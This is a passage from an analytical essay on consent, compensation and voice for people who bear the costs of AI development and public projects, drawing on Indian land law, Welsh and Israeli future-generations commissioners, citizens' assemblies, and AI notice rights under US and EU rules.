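Delaying AI services for the sake of safety would also impose losses on customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines a policy in which a company first devotes all its computing power to safety and then catches up, with a delay of up to a year. If safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. Counting only the first two years, they would lose all of the services' value. These numbers again start from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the value of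 the services doesn't separately count lives that AI might save.

### Has anyone agreed to either risk?

AI developers are making a decision for eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. A heart patient, by contrast, decides for herself whether to have an operation. Her surgeon wouldn't die with her if it failed, but he also couldn't operate on her whole town without asking. The timing of AI is also the same for everyone, so it can't suit both an 80-year-old with cancer, who may want it tomorrow, and her healthy granddaughter, who would be safer waiting ten years.

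*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that the people most exposed to AI's harms were not those most responsible for preventing them. The experts assigned that responsibility mainly to developers and governments. They estimated that even if these groups took cost-effective precautions, each of the 24 risks in the survey would have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The study points out that airline passengers also depend on engineers and regulators, but passengers can choose whether to fly.

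Bostrom's paper makes the strong counterargument that cancer patients haven't agreed to a delay either. If AI development pauses for five years and would otherwise have led to a cure after two, some of them will die because of a decision they had no part in. They are statistical victims, since nobody will ever know which of them AI would have saved.

Some people would answer that a pause only fails to help these patients, while a disastrous launch would kill people. That distinction applies best to a company that decides on its own to wait. A government that bans development also stops willing developers from treating willing patients. But a ban need not cover all AI. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could come from specialised AI or from research without AI, and that such a breakthrough could justify waiting much longer for the most powerful systems. Patients therefore have a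 stronger complaint against a pause that stops medical AI than against one that covers only the most powerful systems.

Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Counting them would make waiting more attractive, as long as waiting makes the launch safer, because nobody would be born after an extinction. Jones does count them, but in his model this can favour the gamble, because future people would also live longer if AI doubled life expectancy. When he gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for an AI that also brings unlimited consumption rises from about 30% to 91% at a γ of 2. Nobody can ask people not yet born, but it is hard to believe they would accept a 91% chance of never existing in order to live to 200 if they did exist.

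In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent under present circumstances. He is 58, and writes that AI might kill him before he turns 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, a man of his age should be more impatient for AI than a man of 30. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences need not match their calculated interests, because they may disagree about the size of the risk or care about others, and this is a good reason not to treat a calculation as their consent.

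### Could a tax make developers pay?

A tax on harm could make developers take account of costs they now pass on to others. Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate people who lose from it, and to pay for regulators. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public fund.

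To correct the incentive, the tax on each unit of pollution should equal the harm that unit does to others. If a ton of nitrogen oxides did $10,000 of damage to health around Southaven, a plant that emitted 5,000 tons a year would owe $50 million annually. It would owe this whether or not regulators classed its turbines as mobile, and it could reduce the bill by cutting emissions. But the tax would compensate the neighbours only if the government passed the money on to them.

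The effect of a tax also depends on what the government taxes. A tax on electricity encourages companies to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity discourages them from reserving power they won't need. Companies may move to places with lower taxes or pass the cost on to customers. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit harms that violate people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because a company shouldn't be able to buy permission to discriminate.

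Extinction is the hardest harm to tax because nobody could collect the money afterwards, so the government would have to charge for the risk in advance. Suppose training a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, which is 800,000 deaths on average. At the $10 million that Jones uses for an American life, the tax would be $8 trillion. Even at a tenth of that value, it would be $800 billion, which would amount to a ban for most companies. If the true chance were one in a million, the tax at the lower value would be $8 billion, which a large company might well pay. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to set the tax.

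## How can people who bear the costs be given a voice?

A tax could make AI developers pay for the harm they cause, but the people harmed would still have no say in what the developers build. According to the all-affected principle in democratic theory, everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces the principle to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all".

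### Who counts as affected?

For the reservoir, the principle seems to require a vote among the 2,000 valley households and the 100,000 city households. But who is affected depends on which options are on the ballot. If the city could flood a different valley instead, the people there would be affected too, and whoever writes the question can exclude them by leaving that option off. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that the principle is coherent only if it covers everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. That means nearly everyone in the world for nearly every decision, so in his ideal, everybody votes on everything in one global democracy. He admits that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people have so little sympathy for strangers.

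At the scale Goodin has in mind, votes from people with nothing at stake could sometimes change the result, though he isn't worried about including them because he expects them to vote at random and so make no difference. If each household has one vote and follows its own interest, the city leads by 98,000. If eight billion other people voted by tossing coins, chance alone would overturn that lead about one time in seven. People with nothing at stake could abstain, but some would vote anyway, out of sympathy or spite. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that a principle this broad can't do its original job of settling who belongs in which electorate.

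Getting the electorate right wouldn't save the valley either, since it would lose by fifty to one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, would therefore give people power in proportion to their stakes. A person's stake is how much difference the decision makes to her interests, and strong feelings alone don't increase it. If every vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, and people vote in their own interest, then

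a project wins if the sum of the winners' gains > the sum of the losers' losses

If stakes are measured in money, this is the ordinary cost-benefit test, and the city wins by 30 million votes to 20 million. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let analysts give extra priority to people who are worse off. If the valley's households live on half the median income, they would win with 49.2 million votes under the weights described earlier.

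A weighted vote can still produce a different result from an official's calculation, because officials may know how much people have at stake without knowing which side they are on. Suppose city households do each have £300 at stake, but 20,000 of them would lose that much because they fish in the river below the dam. The vote would then go 26 million to 24 million against the reservoir, even without weights for poverty.

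But somebody still has to measure the stakes, and people whose losses officials underestimate would get too few votes. HMRC thought wrongly suspending someone's Child Benefit was a small administrative burden, so it would have given claimants very few votes.

Some philosophers also object that unequal votes would create a hierarchy. Niko Kolodny writes that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say". *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, which quotes him, argues that unequal weights are compatible with equality when stakes differ. This is plausible if the weights change from one decision to the next, so that a valley household's vote counts for more on the reservoir and less on the city's bus routes, but much less plausible if the same people always have the larger stakes.

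Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer proportionality as a guideline and don't insist on exact weights. They also count vetoes and rights of exit as power. Existing institutions give people with a lot at stake a voice in at least four ways.

| Mechanism | How it works | Whom it reaches | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A project needs the permission of people it would harm | Those whom the law recognises as owners or as a community | The law exempts projects or leaves out people without title |
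| Representation | Somebody speaks for people who can't | Infants and people not yet born | Governments ignore the representative or abolish the post |
| Deliberation | Citizens study an issue together and recommend a decision | Usually a random sample of the public | A small minority gets few seats, or officials reject the advice |
| Contest | A person challenges a decision after it is made | Those who know about the decision and can show it was wrong | People don't find out, or the harm is already done |

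### Consent to losing land

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, forbids moving indigenous peoples from their land without their free, prior and informed consent. For projects that affect their land without displacing them, governments must consult them "in order to obtain" consent. Many governments take this to mean they have to ask but can go ahead after a refusal. The declaration isn't legally binding, although some countries have written parts of it into law.

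Indian law gave one such community a real power to refuse a mine. A mining company wanted bauxite from the Niyamgiri hills in Odisha, which are sacred to the Dongria Kondh people. In 2013, India's Supreme Court ruled that village assemblies should consider whether the mine would violate villagers' religious and other rights. All twelve assemblies that met rejected the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission the following year. The state government had chosen those twelve villages from many more, so the result might have been less clear if it had chosen more carefully.

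Most people who lose land to a project aren't indigenous. In India, an 1894 law long gave them almost no voice. Officials invited objections only after giving formal notice of their plan to acquire the land, which made the acquisition a "fait accompli" for the owners, according to TERI (2018), an Indian research institute. The law that replaced it in 2013 requires a study of a project's social effects before most acquisitions, and officials must then publish a summary of the study with their reasons for displacing people. The law also set compensation at two to four times the market rate, according to the research institute PRS Legislative Research.

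The 2013 law also requires consent for some projects. According to its text on the legal database Indian Kanoon, 80% of certain affected families must agree if the land is for a private company, and 70% if it is for a public-private partnership. If an 80% rule applied to the reservoir, 1,600 of the 2,000 households would have to agree. This largely solves the holdout problem, because no single household could demand a fortune to sign if enough others were willing. But officials could still move up to 400 households against their will.

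The law defines affected families broadly enough to include people who depend on forests or water bodies on the land, as People's Archive of Rural India's *The Right to Fair Compensation and Transparency in Land Acquisition* explains. It also provides for the resettlement of landless families. But the consent clause counts only families who own the land or other property, or who received the land under a government scheme. If half the valley's households were tenants and labourers, a private company could displace the whole valley with the consent of 800 owners, who make up 40% of households, even if every tenant and labourer objected.

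The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and campaign group, notes that many tribal areas have no clear individual ownership, so it may not be obvious whose signature to collect. The law partly deals with this by requiring the consent of village assemblies or councils in areas where India's constitution gives tribal peoples special protection. Elsewhere, the government needs no consent for projects it owns and runs, which would include many dams.

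State governments objected to the law almost at once. Most wanted to scrap the social study, saying that it would delay projects by two years, and they gave the same reason for opposing the consent clause (Business Standard's *Land acquisition law may be eased for PPP projects* (2014)). Such a delay may cost less than it sounds. At HM Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, postponing the whole reservoir by two years would reduce its £10 million net gain by less than £0.7 million. That is about £330 per displaced household, compared with the £10,000 each household stands to lose.

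In December 2014, the central government issued an ordinance that exempted five broad categories of project, including defence and industrial corridors, from the consent rule and let the government waive the social study for them (PRS Legislative Research, *Explained changes that NDA wants to bring to land law*). Opposition in parliament stopped the government from making these changes permanent, but states could pass their own versions. By September 2017, Tamil Nadu, Gujarat, Maharashtra, Telangana, Rajasthan and Jharkhand had adopted the ordinance's exemptions (GOI Monitor, 2017). A bill in Assam would also have exempted defence and national security projects (Mishra and Jain, 2023, *The Right to Fair Compensation and Transparency in Land Acquisition*). An Indian family's right to refuse therefore depends on who wants the land, what it is for and which state the family lives in.

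### Speaking for people who can't speak

Nobody can ask for the consent of the households that may have to leave their homes below the dam in 60 years. Parents can speak for their children, but Goodin argues that such ties weaken with each generation. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a woman alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the generation born 300 years from now. (Goodin says 256, which is the number after eight generations, not ten.) She can't know what they will want, and each of them will have 1,023 other ancestors from her generation with just as much responsibility.

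Goodin would rely on public policy. A "Commissioner of the Future" could complain when a government broke its duties to later generations, but only if the law defined those duties. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead leave future people's interests to the whole electorate. They think that assuming voters don't care about the future would be insulting and might be self-fulfilling.

Wales has had a commissioner roughly like Goodin's since 2016. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can advise them, examine how well they do this and recommend changes. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to, and must publish its response. The commissioner can't veto a project or fine anyone.

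The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport. In 2019, the Welsh government cancelled it because of its cost and its effect on the environment, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Howe's objections may have helped, but nobody can tell how much. If a Welsh council proposed the reservoir, the commissioner could make the council explain in public why it had discounted a future loss of £20 million to £2.9 million. The council could still go ahead if it had a good answer.

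In 2001, Israel's parliament gave its Commission for Future Generations the power to demand information from government bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice let it delay legislation. Parliament didn't appoint a new commissioner when the first one's term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the office. Goodin argues that a majority acts undemocratically if it removes such protection, because future people's interests limit what today's voters may legitimately decide. But future people, who have the best reason to object to the removal, cannot do so.

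A commissioner also has to decide which future people to speak for. The city's future residents will want the water, while those living below the dam will want to be safe. A commissioner who represents "future generations" as a single group could easily overlook the smaller number of people below the dam, just as a council can overlook the valley today.

### Citizens' assemblies and losers' consent

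Members of a citizens' assembly hear from experts and from people with a stake in the issue, discuss what they heard and make recommendations. The organisers usually choose members by lottery, so that the group resembles the wider population. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

Choosing members at random gives a small minority little protection. If organisers drew 100 members from the city and the valley by lottery, they could expect two from the valley, with a 14% chance of none. Reserving half the seats for valley households would come closer to giving people a say in proportion to their stakes. But the members would still have only as much power as the government gave them. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without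 filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them.

In-person deliberation is also expensive. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and Collective Decisions* that assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and often have room for only 100 to 200 people. They tested whether AI could bring some of the benefits to more people, and in particular whether it could strengthen losers' consent, the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as fair.

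In the experiment, 181 Americans voted on a $30 minimum wage, on using race and gender in hiring, and on giving priority to domestic workers. About half of them had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a chart of other people's positions, which a language model had predicted from interviews. They could click on a person in the chart to hear that person describe relevant experiences in their own voice. All the participants then learned that the decision had gone against them.

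Among people who had not given an interview, seeing the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw it would trust the decision more than about three quarters of those who hadn't seen it. Participants also reported a better understanding of how the decision was reached. They seemed somewhat more willing to abide by it, but that could be due to chance. The chart had no clear effect on their own positions.

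The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on their trust. It also seemed to weaken the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing. If so, displaced people whom a government listens to carefully and then overrules may be less willing to accept its decision than people it never consulted.

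The decisions were simulated, so the participants had little to lose. A family about to lose its home might not trust the result more after hearing from people in the city who want the water.

### Challenging a decision after it is made

A person can usually challenge a decision only if she knows about it and the reasons for it. The Dutch tax office didn't give parents those reasons. She also needs someone with the power to change the decision, and a way to recover what she lost. Many people drop out before the end of this process. If half of all wrongly suspended claimants understand the letter, half of those appeal, and 80% of those win, only one in five gets the money back. Even successful appeals may help nobody else, as Robodebt showed.

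When AI is used in a decision, a claimant may also not know that a system was involved. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined whether American states give people a way to find out and object. They collected 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI advisory council. They then closely read the rules for North Carolina's own AI systems to see who is affected, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct a mistake.

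North Carolina's agencies must inventory and monitor their AI systems and notify people whom a system may affect. But the document that imposes the notice requirement says it creates no enforceable right, so a claimant can't use it to demand a notice that an agency fails to send. In the documents they examined, Gaikwad and colleagues found no instrument in effect that gives benefits claimants an AI-specific right to learn that an agency used AI, to challenge the AI's role or to have an AI-related error corrected.

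The finding describes North Carolina on 8 September 2026, and a law outside the collection could change it. Claimants there can also still appeal as usual to the county, the state and then the courts. They can read their case file when they appeal, but someone who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to ask about it. The state's plan recommends telling benefits applicants about AI use by March 2027 and says that AI systems don't make final decisions on benefits, but neither gives claimants a new way to complain.

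Rights to notice can also disappear quickly. In 2024, the US government told federal agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. The memorandum that replaced this guidance in April 2025 kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 provides for notice, correction and human review. The state's attorney general will enforce it, and consumers can't sue under it.

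People harmed by someone else's AI agent may not know which organisation to complain to. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that these people may need much less information than an auditor would. If an agent changes a man's flight by mistake, he needs to know what it did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get the mistake corrected. He doesn't need a full record of the agent's reasoning, which might also reveal other people's private information.

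### The European Union's impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to consider the people an AI system could harm before they start using it. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many of the systems the law calls high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance.

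Before first using the system, such an organisation must describe how it will use it, how often and for how long. It must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that setting, and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

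An agency that properly assessed a system like Robodebt would have had to ask what happens to people with uneven earnings and to people too ill to answer a letter. The assessment gives these people standing but doesn't guarantee them a voice, because the article doesn't require the agency to consult them. The law's preamble only suggests involving their representatives where appropriate. An agency may therefore leave out a group it has never thought of, and nobody from that group will be there to point out the omission.

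The assessment also covers only people affected by the use of a system, so pollution from a data centre wouldn't be a reason to include the residents of Southaven. Most private employers don't have to carry out an assessment, even if they use AI to choose whom to hire.

The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Gaikwad and colleagues note. Until then, a European benefits agency can start using such a system without the assessment, although data protection law may require a different assessment.

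### Can consultation make a bad decision look legitimate?

A government that has already made a decision may consult people only so that it can say it consulted them. Lohmann (1998), in *Whose Voice Is Speaking?*, a briefing for a British campaign group, makes this objection to opinion polls and willingness-to-pay surveys. One such survey asked people what they would pay for a wildlife scheme on the Pevensey Levels, a wetland in southern England. A participant feared that officials could later cancel the funding and answer any protest with "well, we took public opinion".

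Officials can also change people's answers when recording them. When a British commission was choosing a site for a third London airport around 1970, some people said that no sum would compensate them for losing their homes. The commission treated this refusal as a demand for 200% more than the market value.

The experiment by Fulay and colleagues gives the objection some support, though they didn't set out to test it. The researchers fixed the outcome in advance to go against each participant, then selected the people in each chart so that average support matched that outcome. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and opponents saw mostly supporters. Trust still rose, so higher trust is poor evidence that people had a voice. The voices in the chart were real, and the researchers had good reasons for the design, but a government could use the same method to win acceptance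 for a decision it had already made.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn of a similar risk they call "legitimacy before protection". Public inventories and plans may persuade people that the government has AI under control before anyone has gained a right to challenge it. They haven't shown that this is happening in North Carolina, but they explain how to find out. If officials cite the state's plan or its public lists of AI systems as proof that people are protected, or as a reason to wait, the warning will look justified. If officials only repeat the plan's promises when the deadlines arrive, this will suggest they are putting off the protections. If they name an office that must answer complaints and propose laws to match the recommendations, the state was probably just taking the steps in order.

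Consultation can still be useful, because even a hearing that is unlikely to change the decision can bring out facts that a court or a newspaper later uses. But holding a consultation doesn't prove that people had a voice. A council could make its consultation more credible by publishing beforehand what evidence would make it abandon the reservoir, and by letting an independent inspector decide whether the valley's residents have provided that evidence. Afterwards it could report which parts of the plan had changed and why. If councils did this for every project, the public could see how often objections made a difference.

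How governments react to a mechanism is also some evidence of its power. Indian states would have had little reason to legislate around a consent clause that couldn't stop anything.
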